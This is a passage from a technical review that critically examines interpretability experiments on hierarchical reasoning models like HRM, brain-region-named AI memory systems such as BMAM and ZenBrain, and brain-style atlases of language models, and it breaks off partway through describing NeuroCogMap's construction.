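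The two-speed model has other features that the flat one lacks. Its output mixes both states with the encoded text, and each state changes through a learned gate that keeps part of the old value and adds a scaled-down version of the new one. That gate works much like the averaging in STRM. In Glass and colleagues' Sudoku experiments, averaging at a single speed closed most of the gap between the worst version and the best. Adding the gate to Han's flat language model might also close most of the gap with the two-speed one, and would be a simple test.

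## Using the two levels to find out what the model does

HRM produces no written reasoning, so researchers have to work out what it does from its internal states. Rodrigues and Kang argue that hierarchy aids interpretability, based on a comparison with flat models and on experiments that alter HRM's two states separately.

### How close the comparison was

Rodrigues and Kang trained four models without levels on the Sudoku data and tested them on 500 puzzles. Two refine a single state over 16 steps. The other two, a plain transformer and a GRU (an older type of network that reads the squares in sequence), make one pass. The table shows each model's results at the point in training where it filled in the most squares correctly.

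| Model | Parameters | Steps | Squares correct | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent transformer | 27 million | 16 | 81.4% | 51.4% |
| Universal Transformer | 28 million | 16 | 80.7% | 48.4% |
| Plain transformer | 27 million | 1 | 61.9% | 0.2% |
| GRU | 25 million | 1 | 49.6% | 0.0% |

Repeated refinement clearly matters on this task, since the models that make one pass solve almost no puzzles. Rodrigues and Kang report that the recurrent transformer solved slightly more puzzles than HRM, but their table gives no score for HRM. HRM's designers reported 55.0% on the full test set, and it solved 93 of 200 puzzles (46.5%) in another of Rodrigues and Kang's analyses. With 500 puzzles, chance can easily move a score by two points, so it is safest to treat the two models as about equal.

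HRM had the advantage of more computation, since its 16 segments amount to 384 layers, against 8 × 16 = 128 for the recurrent transformer. The flat models had a different advantage, because Rodrigues and Kang picked the point in training when each one scored best on the same 500 test puzzles. After two more passes through the training data, the recurrent transformer's score had fallen from 51.4% to 25.4%, and the Universal Transformer's from 48.4% to 9.6%. Glass and colleagues would expect such a fall, since they argue that a single fast state lets a network memorise its training puzzles. Rodrigues and Kang tested only one finished version of HRM, so we can't tell whether its score would have stayed stable for longer.

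### Changing one state at a time

Rodrigues and Kang number HRM's 16 segments from 0 to 15. At a chosen segment, they set a state to zero, froze it from then on, or replaced it with the same state from another puzzle (the donor). The Sudoku columns below show the change in the percentage of correct squares, which is about 80% without intervention. The maze columns show the change in the percentage of mazes with a valid path from start to goal, which is about 93% without intervention.

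| Intervention | Sudoku, z_H | Sudoku, z_L | Mazes, z_H | Mazes, z_L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero at every segment | −19.3 | −19.3 | −32.5 | −8.5 |
| Zero at segment 12 only | −13.0 | −0.3 | −2.5 | −0.5 |
| Freeze from segment 4 | −2.0 | +0.2 | +0.7 | +0.1 |
| Insert a donor's state at segment 4 | −60.6 | −2.3 | −0.8 | −43.2 |

Zeroing either state at every segment lowers HRM's accuracy on Sudoku to 62.5% of squares, about the same as the plain transformer's after one pass. HRM therefore seems to need both states to gain anything from its later segments. But it recovers from losing z_L once and doesn't fully recover from losing z_H. This is probably because the low-level module can rebuild z_L from the puzzle and z_H, while no other part of the model keeps an adequate copy of the partial solution in z_H.

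The damage from a single zeroing of z_H grows from 6.8 points at the first segment to 26.0 at the last. Rodrigues and Kang see this as a sign that z_H gradually builds up the solution. But zeroing z_H later also leaves the model fewer segments in which to recover, so the damage could grow even if z_H held equally useful information throughout. The results of freezing z_H are similarly hard to interpret. Freezing does 9.1 points of damage near the start and less later on, but the output network reads only z_H, so freezing it mostly keeps the answer from changing.

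Copying z_H from one segment to another within the same puzzle avoids some of these difficulties. When Rodrigues and Kang copied it from segment 9, 12 or 15 back to segment 2, accuracy rose by 0.6 to 0.8 points. Copying it from segment 10 forward to segments 13–15 lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 0.6 points. Both changes are in the direction we would expect if z_H improves over time. Their small size is unsurprising, because a head start can't help with puzzles that HRM would have solved by the end anyway.

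The donor experiments are the most convincing. When Rodrigues and Kang inserted a donor's z_H at the last segment, accuracy fell from 78.3% to 11.6%. That is about what the model would score by answering a different puzzle, since two unrelated Sudoku solutions agree on about one square in nine (11.1%) by chance. The model's output also shifted towards the donor's constraints and overwrote some of the given clues. Inserting a donor's z_L at the same point lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. For this trained model, there is little doubt that z_H carries the evolving Sudoku solution.

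### A different division of labour on mazes

On mazes, the two kinds of intervention seem to give conflicting results. Zeroing z_H at the last segment alone lowers the rate of valid paths by 38.5 points, while zeroing z_L at any one segment lowers it by at most 4.5, which suggests that z_H matters more. But replacing z_L with a donor's lowers the rate by 43 to 56 points from segment 4 onwards, while replacing z_H has little effect until the last segment, where it lowers the rate by 26 points.

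*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) helps explain this. The study disabled neurons in a language model in several ways and found that inserting activity from another input did the most harm, because such activity is "actively misleading" as well as uninformative. The low-level module in HRM receives the maze at every step, so it can probably work out a route again after z_L is zeroed. If z_L is instead patched with information from a different maze, the module continues from that. Zeroing tests whether the model can do without a state, and patching tests how much the state influences the result when it is present. On this reading, z_L strongly influences the path but is replaceable, while z_H matters mainly at the end, when the output network reads it.

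Rodrigues and Kang conclude that z_L is the stronger carrier of the intermediate path. Their evidence that z_L influences the path is better than their evidence that it contains one. They measured how many paths became invalid, which could happen because the donor's state disrupted the model in some general way. Showing that the new paths follow the donor's route, as the patched Sudokus followed the donor's constraints, would be more convincing.

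The result still shows how assigning each level a fixed function can fail. Someone who had learned from Sudoku that z_H stores the solution and z_L is scratch space would expect a donor's z_L to do little harm in a maze, and would be wrong by more than 40 points. The division into z_H and z_L remains usable on both tasks.

We can't be sure that the task caused the difference, though, because Rodrigues and Kang compared only one model trained on Sudokus with one trained on mazes, and roles might also vary between models trained on the same task. *One Model, Two Roles* (Shen, Su and Kyrillidis, 2026) studied this in AIR, a model that keeps HRM's two states and its training shortcut but uses one network for both updates. Shen and colleagues trained five copies on each task. In every copy, z_H decoded to a complete answer, while z_L left some squares undecided.

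The way the states depended on each other varied more between copies. Shen and colleagues froze z_L in three of the Sudoku copies and counted how often the digits decoded from z_H changed. The average rose from 250 changes per puzzle to 918, but the whole increase came from one copy, and the count fell in the other two. A second HRM trained on mazes might therefore respond differently from the one that Rodrigues and Kang examined.

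The tasks somewhat support their explanation. HRM draws a valid path in 24.7% of mazes after the first segment and 88.7% after the second, and the rate then levels off near 93%. According to *When Recursive Models Finish Computing* (2026), TRM also solves most mazes within its first few steps. When a task is nearly finished after two segments, refining z_H slowly can add little.

### Information that the model may not use

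Interventions on whole states show where something important is, but not what it is. Rodrigues and Kang tried to find out with probes, and many of their probes were about 90% accurate, but some of the scores are close to what a probe would get by always giving the most common answer. HRM draws a valid path in about 92% of the test mazes, so a probe that always answered "valid" would be right about 92% of the time. The trained probes scored 95.7% on z_H and 92.1% on z_L. HRM also fills in about 80% of Sudoku squares correctly, so always answering "correct" would score about 80%, and the probes that predicted whether a square was correct scored about 83%.

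Probes that had to choose each square's digit from ten possibilities give better evidence. They scored 98.9% on z_H and 90.9% on z_L at the last segment, so both states contain most of the answer. However, swapping in a donor's z_H rewrites the output, while swapping in a donor's z_L barely affects it. With probes alone, Rodrigues and Kang would have missed most of the difference between the two states.

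HRM performs about as well without the directions that the probes read as without random ones, and the arithmetic of deletion suggests a possible reason. A linear probe works by measuring how far a state extends along some direction **w**, which has length 1. Deletion subtracts exactly that part:

```
z ← z − (z · w) w
```

If **z** is (3, 4) and **w** is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). The probe can no longer distinguish between states, but the model may still encode the same information along other directions.

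The information does seem to be spread over several directions. Training a probe repeatedly for the same Sudoku property gave directions with an average cosine similarity of about 0.71, where 1 means identical. The probes for repeated digits in a row, a column and a box pointed in almost the same direction (about 0.95), so they may all detect a general sign that something is wrong with a square. These results don't show whether HRM uses that sign to correct its answer or only produces it along the way. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) similarly concludes that, in other models that reason in internal states, a direction can be readable without affecting behaviour.

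### Looking for important features

Rodrigues and Kang also used a sparse autoencoder to look for smaller parts. This is a second network that rewrites a state as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero for any one input, and then rebuilds the state from that list. Researchers hope that each entry, called a feature, will stand for something recognisable, such as a repeated digit in a row. Their autoencoder turned the 512 numbers for each square into 2,048 features.

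They set the 50 most strongly active features to zero, rebuilt the state and let HRM continue, then repeated this with 50 random features. If HRM depended mainly on a few features, removing the top 50 should have done more damage than removing the random ones.

| Model and task | Top 50 removed | Random 50 removed |
|---|---|---|
| HRM, Sudoku | −3.63 | −3.42 |
| HRM, mazes | −2.99 | −3.35 |
| HRM, ARC-AGI-2 | +1.27 | +1.28 |
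| HRM with errors traced through each whole segment, Sudoku | −29.64 | −29.63 |

The figures are percentage-point changes in correct squares or, for mazes, in valid paths. None of the differences between the columns is statistically significant. The last row tests whether HRM's shortcut for tracing errors had prevented compact features from forming. Without the shortcut, the intervention did far more damage, but the top features still mattered no more than random ones. Individual features didn't match Sudoku concepts either. The feature most closely related to repeated digits in a box correlated at 0.41 with that property and 0.40 with another.

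Rodrigues and Kang conclude that HRM's computation is distributed across the state. That may be true, but autoencoder error could also explain the near-identical numbers. An autoencoder rebuilds a state imperfectly, so just passing the state through it can change HRM's answers. They measured both columns against runs without any intervention, so this error would count as damage in both.

Two other results support this. Of the 2,048 Sudoku features, 1,799 were active less than 0.1% of the time or never. If Rodrigues and Kang drew the random sets from the whole list, a typical set of 50 had only about six features that were active more often. It is hard to see why removing such a set would do as much damage as removing the 50 most active features. Removing 32 features also lowered accuracy by about 12 points, whichever way they chose them, but removing 64 lowered it by only about 4. They could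 check this by rebuilding the state with every feature left in. If accuracy fell by about the same amount, the table would be little evidence of how HRM distributes its computation.

The two labelled states are the smallest parts of HRM that researchers have so far shown to have clearly different effects. Neither the probes nor the autoencoder revealed reliable landmarks inside them.

### Explaining failures without the levels

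Some useful explanations of HRM don't need the two levels. In *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, Ren and Liu (2026) studied why HRM fails. They considered the two modules irrelevant to that question and treated each segment as a single step from one state to the next, setting aside what happens inside it.

Ren and Liu began with the finding that HRM can solve very hard Sudokus but sometimes gets a puzzle with one empty square wrong. On such easy puzzles, it often finds the answer and then changes it, staying stable only about 75% of the time. HRM's training shortcut assumes that the state settles, but the model trains only on very hard puzzles, so it gets little practice at leaving a finished grid alone. When Ren and Liu added easier versions of the training puzzles, these failures disappeared, and accuracy on hard puzzles rose from 55.0% to 59.9%.

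They also found that HRM rarely improves its answer steadily on hard puzzles. The error stays level for many segments before dropping to zero almost at once, or it never drops. In some failures the state settles at a false fixed point, a wrong answer that pulls nearby states towards it. In one example they mapped, moving from the false point towards the correct one increased the number of broken Sudoku rules before reducing it.

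It's safer to say that z_H stores HRM's current attempt than to call it a progressively refined solution, as Rodrigues and Kang do. Their accuracy figures are averages over many puzzles, and an average can rise smoothly even if each answer improves suddenly. For example, if HRM solves four puzzles at segments 2, 5, 9 and 12, the share it has solved climbs gradually from 25% to 100%, although no single answer improved gradually. Ren and Liu saw this contrast between their average and individual error curves.

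If HRM gets stuck near wrong answers, starting it from different places should help. Ren and Liu gave it nine versions of each puzzle with the digits relabelled and took a majority vote among the runs that finished, which raised accuracy from 55.0% to 73.2%. Adding the easier puzzles to training and including votes from the model at ten stages of training raised it to 96.9%. Voting takes many runs per puzzle, so this isn't a fair comparison with a single run of HRM. But the gains support the explanation that HRM gets stuck, which doesn't depend on a distinction between planning and detailed work.

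Even so, Ren and Liu relied on the division in part, because they tracked only z_H from segment to segment. They describe z_L as starting afresh in each segment, which would make z_H a complete record of what the model carries forward. Rodrigues and Kang describe both states as carrying over, and their maze results fit that better, since the damage from a donor's z_L lasts until the final answer. Leaving out z_L probably matters little on Sudoku, Ren and Liu's main subject, but it could hide something important on mazes.

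### How far each level reaches

The names "high-level" and "low-level" also suggest that z_H deals with the whole puzzle and z_L with small neighbourhoods. In *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning*, Miyanishi and Morimura (2026) measured this by adding noise to a state at one square and recording how much the state then changed at every square. Their locality score is the share of the total change that stays within a neighbourhood chosen in advance: the same 3 × 3 box in Sudoku, the adjacent squares along the path in a maze, or the same coloured object in ARC-AGI.

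In all six combinations of HRM or TRM with the three tasks, z_H had a locality score at least as high as z_L's, whereas z_L should have scored higher if the names were accurate. The difference was negligible for HRM on Sudoku (0.374 for z_H against 0.371 for z_L) and large for TRM on mazes (0.580 against 0.032, where chance would give 0.026). The changes in z_H could still spread more widely over later cycles.

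Other measurements fit the names "low-level" and "high-level" better. Miyanishi and Morimura calculated the effect of extremely small changes in HRM and found that low-level updates were more local than high-level ones on mazes and Sudoku. Shen and colleagues examined AIR's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each square draws on every other square. In both tasks, low-level updates drew more on nearby squares than high-level updates did. In the deepest layer on Sudoku, low-level updates gave about 47% more attention to squares in the same row, column or box.

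These findings can all be true, because where an update gets its information and where a disturbance ends up are different things. Miyanishi and Morimura conclude that "local" and "global" aren't fixed properties of a named state. Like Rodrigues and Kang, they use the labels to state a guess about each level precisely enough to find that it was wrong, or right only under some conditions.

### The missing comparison

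Rodrigues and Kang applied their interventions only to HRM. But if hierarchy is an inductive bias for interpretability, as they argue, HRM should be easier to understand than a similar model without it. To test this, they could have divided the flat recurrent transformer's state into two arbitrary halves, then zeroed, frozen and patched each half. No published study seems to have done this with any flat model.

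Earlier work used similar random controls. *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models* (2020) disabled small groups of units in an LSTM, an older type of language model, and compared each group with equally many random units from the same layer. This comparison was needed to tell whether either group was special. Disabling nine "controller" units did more harm than disabling random ones. Disabling ten "integrator" units did less harm than disabling random ones overall, but more at the ends of sentences.

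Shen and colleagues tested the closest thing to an arbitrary split in a model like HRM. In the normal version of AIR, only the low-level updates receive the puzzle. In a symmetric version, both kinds of update receive it, so the shared network's inputs no longer show which state it is updating. This version still has two states, z_H and z_L, but the visible difference between them nearly vanished, and z_L no longer left squares undecided. Having two states evidently doesn't guarantee that each takes on a recognisable role. This supports Rodrigues and Kang's view that a built-in difference can help researchers, and it suggests that an arbitrary split would help less.

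But the same change also made the model worse at Sudoku. Versions that treated the states differently solved about 59% of the puzzles, while symmetric versions and a version with only one state solved about 51%. On mazes the gap was about three points and mostly not statistically significant. When Shen and colleagues gave the symmetric model a separate marker for the state it was updating, its Sudoku score recovered to 58.2%. In AIR, then, the difference that made the states easier to interpret also improved performance on Sudoku.

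The symmetric model also shows why different responses to an intervention are weak evidence of different roles. On mazes, freezing its z_H almost stopped changes in z_L, while freezing z_L caused a burst of changes in z_H, even though the decoded states no longer showed distinct roles. The two states still followed different schedules, and only z_H fed the output, which may be enough to explain the different responses. Some of the contrasts Rodrigues and Kang found in HRM could have the same cause.

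STRM, which Glass and colleagues built with fast and slow channels in one state, would allow a cleaner test. Researchers could divide the same trained state by speed or at random and see which division better predicts what happens when they alter each half. Until someone makes this comparison, Rodrigues and Kang's experiments show that the two levels are useful for studying HRM, but not that HRM is easier to study than the flat transformer that matched its performance. A flat model also has steps, layers and squares that researchers can alter one at a time, and Ren and Liu learned a great deal about HRM by following a single state from one segment to the next.

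## AI systems with modules named after brain regions

Some designers name parts of their systems after particular brain regions, such as the hippocampus or the amygdala. These names are more specific than "high-level module" because readers already associate the regions with functions. In neuroscience, a region's name also marks a place in the tissue, but a software module has no such place, so almost everything the name "hippocampus" adds is a claim about what the module does. For each system, we can ask whether the named part exists as a working mechanism, whether it changes the system's score, and whether it changes what happens inside the system.

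CORnet-S, an image classifier from 2019, has four areas called V1, V2, V4 and IT, after stages of the ventral stream. Reviewers asked why it should have four. Felleman and Van Essen ranked 32 areas, so the designers had to choose how many to build, though the names make the number look like a fact about the brain.

### A memory store called the hippocampus

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so an assistant that talks to the same person for months needs a separate memory. *BMAM* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides this memory among five modules named after brain regions. To answer a question, BMAM searches the modules in parallel, merges the results, and searches again if the evidence seems insufficient. It then gives the evidence to a language model, which writes the answer.

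BMAM correctly answered 78.45% of the 1,986 questions in LoCoMo, which are about ten long conversations. Li and colleagues re-ran MemOS, a rival system, with the same language model, and it scored 73.90%. They then removed BMAM's modules one at a time and tested each version on the 199 questions about one conversation.

| Module removed | What the module does | Correct answers | Change in points | p-value |
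|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 154 | – | – |
| Hippocampus | Stores dated episodes | 105 | −24.6 | < 0.001 |
| Amygdala | Marks important memories | 150 | −2.0 | 0.64 |
| Basal ganglia | Stores habits and procedures | 153 | −0.5 | 0.90 |
| Temporal lobe | Stores general facts | 162 | +4.0 | 0.32 |
| Prefrontal cortex | Chooses where to search, holds recent context | 164 | +5.0 | 0.21 |

All five modules exist as working code, but only the hippocampus module had a statistically significant effect. With only 199 questions, a real effect of several points could easily go undetected, so the other four modules may also have effects.

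Removing the hippocampus module was bound to lower BMAM's score, because the module holds the record of the conversation that the questions are about. The effect is therefore less remarkable than it might seem from the module's name. The 24.6-point drop also understates the damage, because 47 of the questions are adversarial ones, which a system with no memory can get right by giving a fixed reply. BMAM answered 42 of these correctly without its hippocampus and 40 with it. On the other 152 questions, its score fell from 75% to 41% when the module was removed.

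The results for pairs of modules are harder to understand. BMAM gave 146 correct answers without the hippocampus and the amygdala, and 148 without the hippocampus and the temporal lobe. Removing a second module seems to restore more than 40 of the 49 answers lost by removing the hippocampus alone. Li and colleagues instead compare the pairs with the complete system and conclude that the hippocampus and amygdala are strongly coupled, which they find consistent with how the two brain regions cooperate in forming memories. A more likely explanation is that the two sets of experiments differed in some way, for example because the hippocampus was still partly active in the second set. If the modules had been called "store 1" and "store 3", the odd result would not have matched any neuroscience, and someone might have checked the code. Until someone does, the 24.6-point drop from removing the hippocampus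 alone is less certain than its p-value implies.

Li and colleagues also suggest that the prefrontal module lowers accuracy on easy questions and raises it on hard ones. Removing the module increased the number of correct answers on open-domain questions from 55 to 63 out of 70, but reduced it from 27 to 21 out of 37 on questions that require several facts. The hypothesis is reasonable, and separate modules make it easy to test, but the drop of six correct answers could easily be due to chance (p is about 0.14 on the kind of test they used for the table).

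The removals can't show that dividing the memory is an advantage, because Li and colleagues didn't build a version with a single store. They say that a later improvement validates the division. Narrower rules for when BMAM should reason about dates raised its accuracy on one type of question in another benchmark, LongMemEval, from 45.2% to 56.4%, but its overall score there fell from 67.6% to 66.8%. The improvement also came from changing the rules for one routine, so it is little evidence about how to divide a memory.

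### Two memory banks and a prefrontal buffer

BMAM's modules surround an ordinary language model, but *A Miniature Brain Transformer* (Jeong, 2026) puts the named parts inside a small network with 3.7 million parameters. Two memory banks stand for the left and right hippocampus, and a "corpus callosum" subtracts some of each bank's content from what the network writes to the other. The "thalamus" limits writing when the network's attention is spread thinly. The "prefrontal cortex" is a buffer that keeps a moving average of recent context and adds it to the network's searches of the banks.

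The network learns two tasks. In the first, it reads 32 pairs of symbols and must recall the partners of four symbols. In the second, it continues a sequence in which each digit is one more than the last, with 0 following 9. The left bank is meant for recall and the right bank for arithmetic.

Jeong uses two measures of whether the banks specialise. Cross-talk is the share of attention that goes to the wrong bank. Separation is how much the left bank dominates on its own task, on a scale from −1 to +1.

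| Version | Recall accuracy | Arithmetic accuracy | Separation | Cross-talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer, no banks | 5.1% | 100% | 0.250 | 0.253 |
| Two banks with corpus callosum | 5.2% | 100% | 0.250 | 0.253 |
| Thalamus added | 5.3% | 100% | 0.252 | 0.251 |
| Amygdala added | 5.0% | 100% | 0.251 | 0.251 |
| Prefrontal buffer added | 4.9% | 100% | 0.501 | 0.002 |
| Cerebellum added | 4.7% | 100% | 0.501 | 0.002 |

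On the stated scale, 0.501 would be only halfway to full separation, although almost no attention goes to the wrong bank. The numbers make more sense if about half of all attention belongs to the recall task. If that half is split evenly between the banks, a quarter of the total goes to the correct bank and a quarter to the wrong one. If it all goes to the left bank, the figures become 0.5 and 0. Separation and cross-talk add up to about 0.50 in every row, so they are effectively one measurement. The first row has a separation of 0.250 although that model has no banks, so 0.25 is presumably the value for no preference.

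The prefrontal buffer clearly changed how the network routes information. Separation stayed near 0.25 for ten passes through the training data and almost doubled on the eleventh. Accuracy didn't change, but it had almost no room to, because arithmetic was perfect in every version and recall was close to the 3% that a model would score by picking one of the 32 partners at random. Jeong thinks 32 pairs are too many for a memory of this size. This experiment can't show whether separate banks improve recall, but one with a shorter list might.

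Jeong also trained the network to specialise, by giving it labels for the two tasks and rewarding it for using the correct bank. The buffer probably helped by signalling the current task to the search. Jeong argues that specialisation needs both the buffer and the inhibition between banks, but this is untested because every version with the buffer also had the inhibition. The buffer also has more than 98,000 parameters, while the thalamus has two and the amygdala one. An ordinary connection of the same size that carried the task label might work just as well.

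It is unclear whether the amygdala module's mechanism fits its name. The module is meant to strengthen memories of surprising inputs, and it uses the size of what the network retrieves as its measure of surprise. Jeong interprets a large value as a sign of novelty in one passage and of familiarity in another, and acknowledges that further experiments are needed to check whether the module responds most to new inputs.

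### Layers that exist only as names

*ZenBrain* (Bering, 2026) describes another memory system for AI agents. Its seven layers are mostly named after kinds of memory, such as "episodic" and "semantic", while the names of other components refer to brain regions and to chemicals such as dopamine. The first version appeared in April 2026. In October, after an audit, Bering published a corrected version that documents in unusual detail where the names don't match the code.

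Bering tested the layers by removing one at a time and moving its contents to the next available layer, so the system lost the division but kept the information. A "flat" version kept everything in a single store. BMAM lacks this comparison.

The system finds memories with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. In the first run, the software could not access an embedding service, so it used meaningless placeholders. The original paper reported the results of that run, and the table compares them with results from a run that used real embeddings. F1 measures how well the words of the retrieved text match the correct answer. The last column shows the share of questions for which the retrieved text contained at least half of the answer's main words.

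| Version | Change in F1, placeholders | Change in F1, real embeddings | Answer words found, real embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | – | – | 45.8% |
| No working memory | 0.0% | 0.0% | 45.8% |
| No short-term memory | 0.0% | 0.0% | 45.8% |
| No episodic memory | −11.8% | −4.5% | 46.8% |
| No semantic memory | −10.6% | −0.7% | 49.3% |
| No procedural memory | −0.6% | +1.0% | 46.6% |
| No core memory | +0.1% | +1.0% | 48.2% |
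| No cross-context memory | 0.0% | 0.0% | 45.8% |
| One flat store | −17.8% | +2.4% | 50.4% |

The rows for short-term and cross-context memory are zero because those layers existed in the test program only as names. But the original paper described them as having no measurable effect, which suggests that there were working layers to test.

The flat store did much worse than the layered system with placeholder embeddings, but with real embeddings it did slightly better on F1 and nearly five points better at finding the answer words. Layers may help retrieval when the embeddings don't capture meaning and hurt it when they do. Only the episodic layer still seems to help, and only on F1, since removing it slightly improved the score for finding the answer words. Bering has withdrawn the claim that the layers improve retrieval.

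ZenBrain's main result doesn't support the layers either. It came from a short scoring routine, not the seven-layer system. The routine answered 47.7% of the questions on LongMemEval correctly, about the same as the rival systems Letta (48.4%) and Mem0 (47.2%). With two of its mechanisms removed, it retrieved exactly the same memories on LoCoMo as a plain similarity search.

A separate simulation tested fifteen components, including one that refers to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. Under mild conditions, removing any one of fourteen components seemed to do no harm. When Bering made the simulated memories fade faster and added more facts and a longer delay, removing any one of nine components lowered the quality score, by between 3% and 94%. Bering calls this "cooperative masking" because the remaining components hide the effect of losing one until conditions get harder.

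The warning about easy tests is a good one, and Jeong's arithmetic task is another example of one. But the simulation used simple stand-ins for the components. The prefrontal one multiplies the rate of forgetting by 0.7, so removing it makes a visible difference only when the other components no longer preserve every fact. This result follows from the 0.7 multiplier and has nothing to do with the prefrontal cortex. Four other components each multiply the relevance of every memory by the same factor. With a factor of 1.05, for example, scores of 0.8 and 0.6 become 0.84 and 0.63. The order of the memories stays the same, so no test of this kind could detect these components.

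Some parts of ZenBrain's private production system have no effect. One calculates levels of dopamine, serotonin and two other signalling chemicals, but no other part uses its output. Another is supposed to keep three copies of each memory, but it saves none because the database column it writes to doesn't exist.

### Brain-like wiring and a preference for vision

*Top-down feedback in deep neural networks leads to functional differences* (Tugsbayar et al., 2026) makes the most careful comparison, which concerns wiring. Its networks have four visual areas (V1, V2, V4 and IT) and three auditory areas (A1, belt and A4). Signals from a lower area drive a higher one, as in an ordinary network, while feedback from a higher area only multiplies activity that is already there. If the driving input to a unit is 4, feedback might raise its activity to 6, but if the input is 0, the activity stays at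 0.

The researchers used the thickness and staining of cell layers in human brain tissue to decide which areas are higher in the hierarchy. In the resulting "brainlike" network, the visual areas drive the auditory areas and receive feedback from them. They compared it with a network that reversed this relationship and with three whose directions they chose by coin toss. All five had the same areas, the same connections and about 280,000 parameters, so they differed only in the direction of the driving signals. The researchers trained each network ten times to recognise spoken digits while it received images of handwritten ones.

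| Wiring | Unclear sound, helpful image: correct | Clear sound, misleading image: correct | Unclear sound, conflicting image: answers that follow the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainlike | 97.2% | 94.4% | 50.9% |
| Reversed | 88.0% | 93.7% | 16.4% |
| Random 1 | 96.8% | 94.5% | 45.2% |
| Random 2 | 87.9% | 94.5% | 16.5% |
| Random 3 | 88.7% | 94.6% | 20.4% |

When the sound was unclear and the image conflicted with it, the brainlike network followed the image three times as often as the reversed one, although the middle column alone suggests that wiring makes no difference. A difference in structure can therefore change behaviour without affecting accuracy on a particular test. Another test may still reveal the difference, as in the first column, where the networks that rely on images make better use of helpful ones.

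Tugsbayar and colleagues compare this preference to the well-known human tendency to trust vision over hearing, but they didn't compare their networks with data from people. The preference reduced accuracy only slightly. In the matching experiments with images as the target, the brainlike network reached 86.8% on unclear images with helpful sounds, against 91.4% for the reversed network, and the two were almost equal on clear images with misleading sounds.

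Wiring mattered far more when the networks learned the visual and auditory tasks together, using a version of feedback that also weakly drives activity. On clear images with misleading sounds, the brainlike network was right 86.4% of the time and the reversed one 28.5%. Tugsbayar and colleagues think this is because the spoken digits are fewer and less varied than the images, and therefore easier to learn. A network biased towards sound can rely on them and neglect the images. If so, the advantage of brainlike wiring depends on the data, and harder sounds might reduce it.

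The first random network also did well without copying brain anatomy. It scored 87.4% on the same test, while the other two scored 39.9% and 43.0%. Three random networks are too few to tell how common good wirings are. In earlier experiments, a network with only driving connections between areas was about as accurate as the brainlike one with weakly driving feedback, but its preference for images or sounds varied more between training runs. The feedback in those experiments seems to have made the network's behaviour more consistent but no more accurate.

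The modules named V2 and auditory belt differ only in their connections, which helped determine what each learned. In the brainlike network, visual areas specialised in images and auditory areas in sounds, as their names suggest. In one random network, V2 became an auditory area. That network performed well on every task, but the label "V2" would have misled anyone looking for its visual processing.

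### Should brain regions guide design from the start?

Advocates of brain-inspired design think designers should build in regional differences from the start. Li and colleagues argue that agents confuse dates, contradict themselves and forget who the user is for different reasons, so no single mechanism can prevent all three. In their view, the brain's separate memory systems already solve this problem. Jeong calls the miniature brain a blueprint for memory in AI and says its modules are more than metaphors because each has a precise mathematical role. A practical reason to build the differences in is that modules may not specialise without help. Jeong's two banks did not specialise until the network had the buffer, even though training rewarded them for it.

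The advocates would need to show that a module's role matches the brain region's and that the system benefits from keeping that role in a separate module. A precise mathematical role isn't enough, because every part of a working program has one. Different failures may well have different causes, but that doesn't show that separate stores prevent them better than one store with a good search. Of the three memory systems, only ZenBrain has a direct test of this, and with real embeddings its flat store did at least as well overall as separate stores.

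The audiovisual networks are better evidence for the advocates. Anatomy suggested a wiring that worked well without any search, and that wiring affected behaviour in a way that people can recognise and test. But the useful part was a rule about which areas drive which others, and an engineer could state and use that rule without mentioning the brain. Brain anatomy seems to be a good source of designs to try, provided that designers test them against reversed, random and flat versions as strictly as they would test any other design.

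BMAM lacks a comparison with a version that has one undivided store. Answering all 1,986 LoCoMo questions with that version would cost about two dollars, based on Li and colleagues' estimate of about a tenth of a cent per question.

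## Brain-style atlases of trained language models

The modules of BMAM and ZenBrain were named before they were built. Researchers can also divide the internals of a trained network into regions and name those. Such labels can't have improved the network, because training ended before anyone wrote them. Any value they have lies in what they help people predict or change.

### An early attempt with image networks

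In *Brain Decodes Deep Nets* (2024), Yang, Gee and Shi proposed using the brain to diagnose image networks. They predicted people's fMRI responses to photographs from a network's internal activity, using whichever layers worked best for each voxel. Their "hierarchy slope" is 1 if the layers follow the order of the brain areas perfectly, starting with V1, and 0 if they don't follow it at all.

Yang and colleagues then trained four networks further on small sets of skin-lesion and satellite images. They concluded that networks with a brain-like order forget less of what they had learned. In the table, the brain score is the share of variation in the fMRI responses that a network predicts, and the "after" column shows the average across the two image sets.

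| Network | Hierarchy slope | Brain score before | Brain score after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.50 | 0.131 | 0.114 | 13% |
| DiNOv2 | 0.41 | 0.128 | 0.084 | 35% |
| MAE | 0.32 | 0.128 | 0.115 | 10% |
| SAM | 0.15 | 0.111 | 0.087 | 22% |

The slope poorly predicts how much the brain score falls. DiNOv2 has the second-steepest slope and its score fell the most, while MAE's fell less than CLIP's. Forgetting usually means getting worse at earlier tasks, which is different from a falling brain score, and Yang and colleagues didn't measure it.

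### How NeuroCogMap draws its map

*NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, July 2026) presents NeuroCogMap, an atlas of a whole language model. The team built it in five steps, mainly for Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, and also made versions for two larger models.

1. **Features.** They ran the model on questions and answers from many benchmarks. Sparse autoencoders, like the one Rodrigues and Kang used on HRM, rewrote the activity of each of the 26 layers as 16,384 features, or about 426,000 in all. The researchers discarded features that were rarely active or that responded to almost everything.
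2. **Parcels.** They grouped features that responded to the same sentences, with a small penalty for combining features from distant layers. A parcel is therefore a list of features and has no single location.
3. **Names.** Another language model read the keywords and 50 of the examples that activated each parcel most. It wrote a name, such as "Country Identification", and a description of 100–200 words.
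4. **Capabilities.** From 5,683 AI papers, they compiled 45 capabilities, such as "verification" and "ethical reasoning", and benchmarks for each. Half of a parcel's link to a capability depends on how active the parcel is on those benchmarks and how much changing it affects the model's answers. The other half depends on how similar the two written descriptions are.
5. **Levels.** They sorted the capabilities into perception, representation, abstraction and application, guided by Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to rank learning goals.

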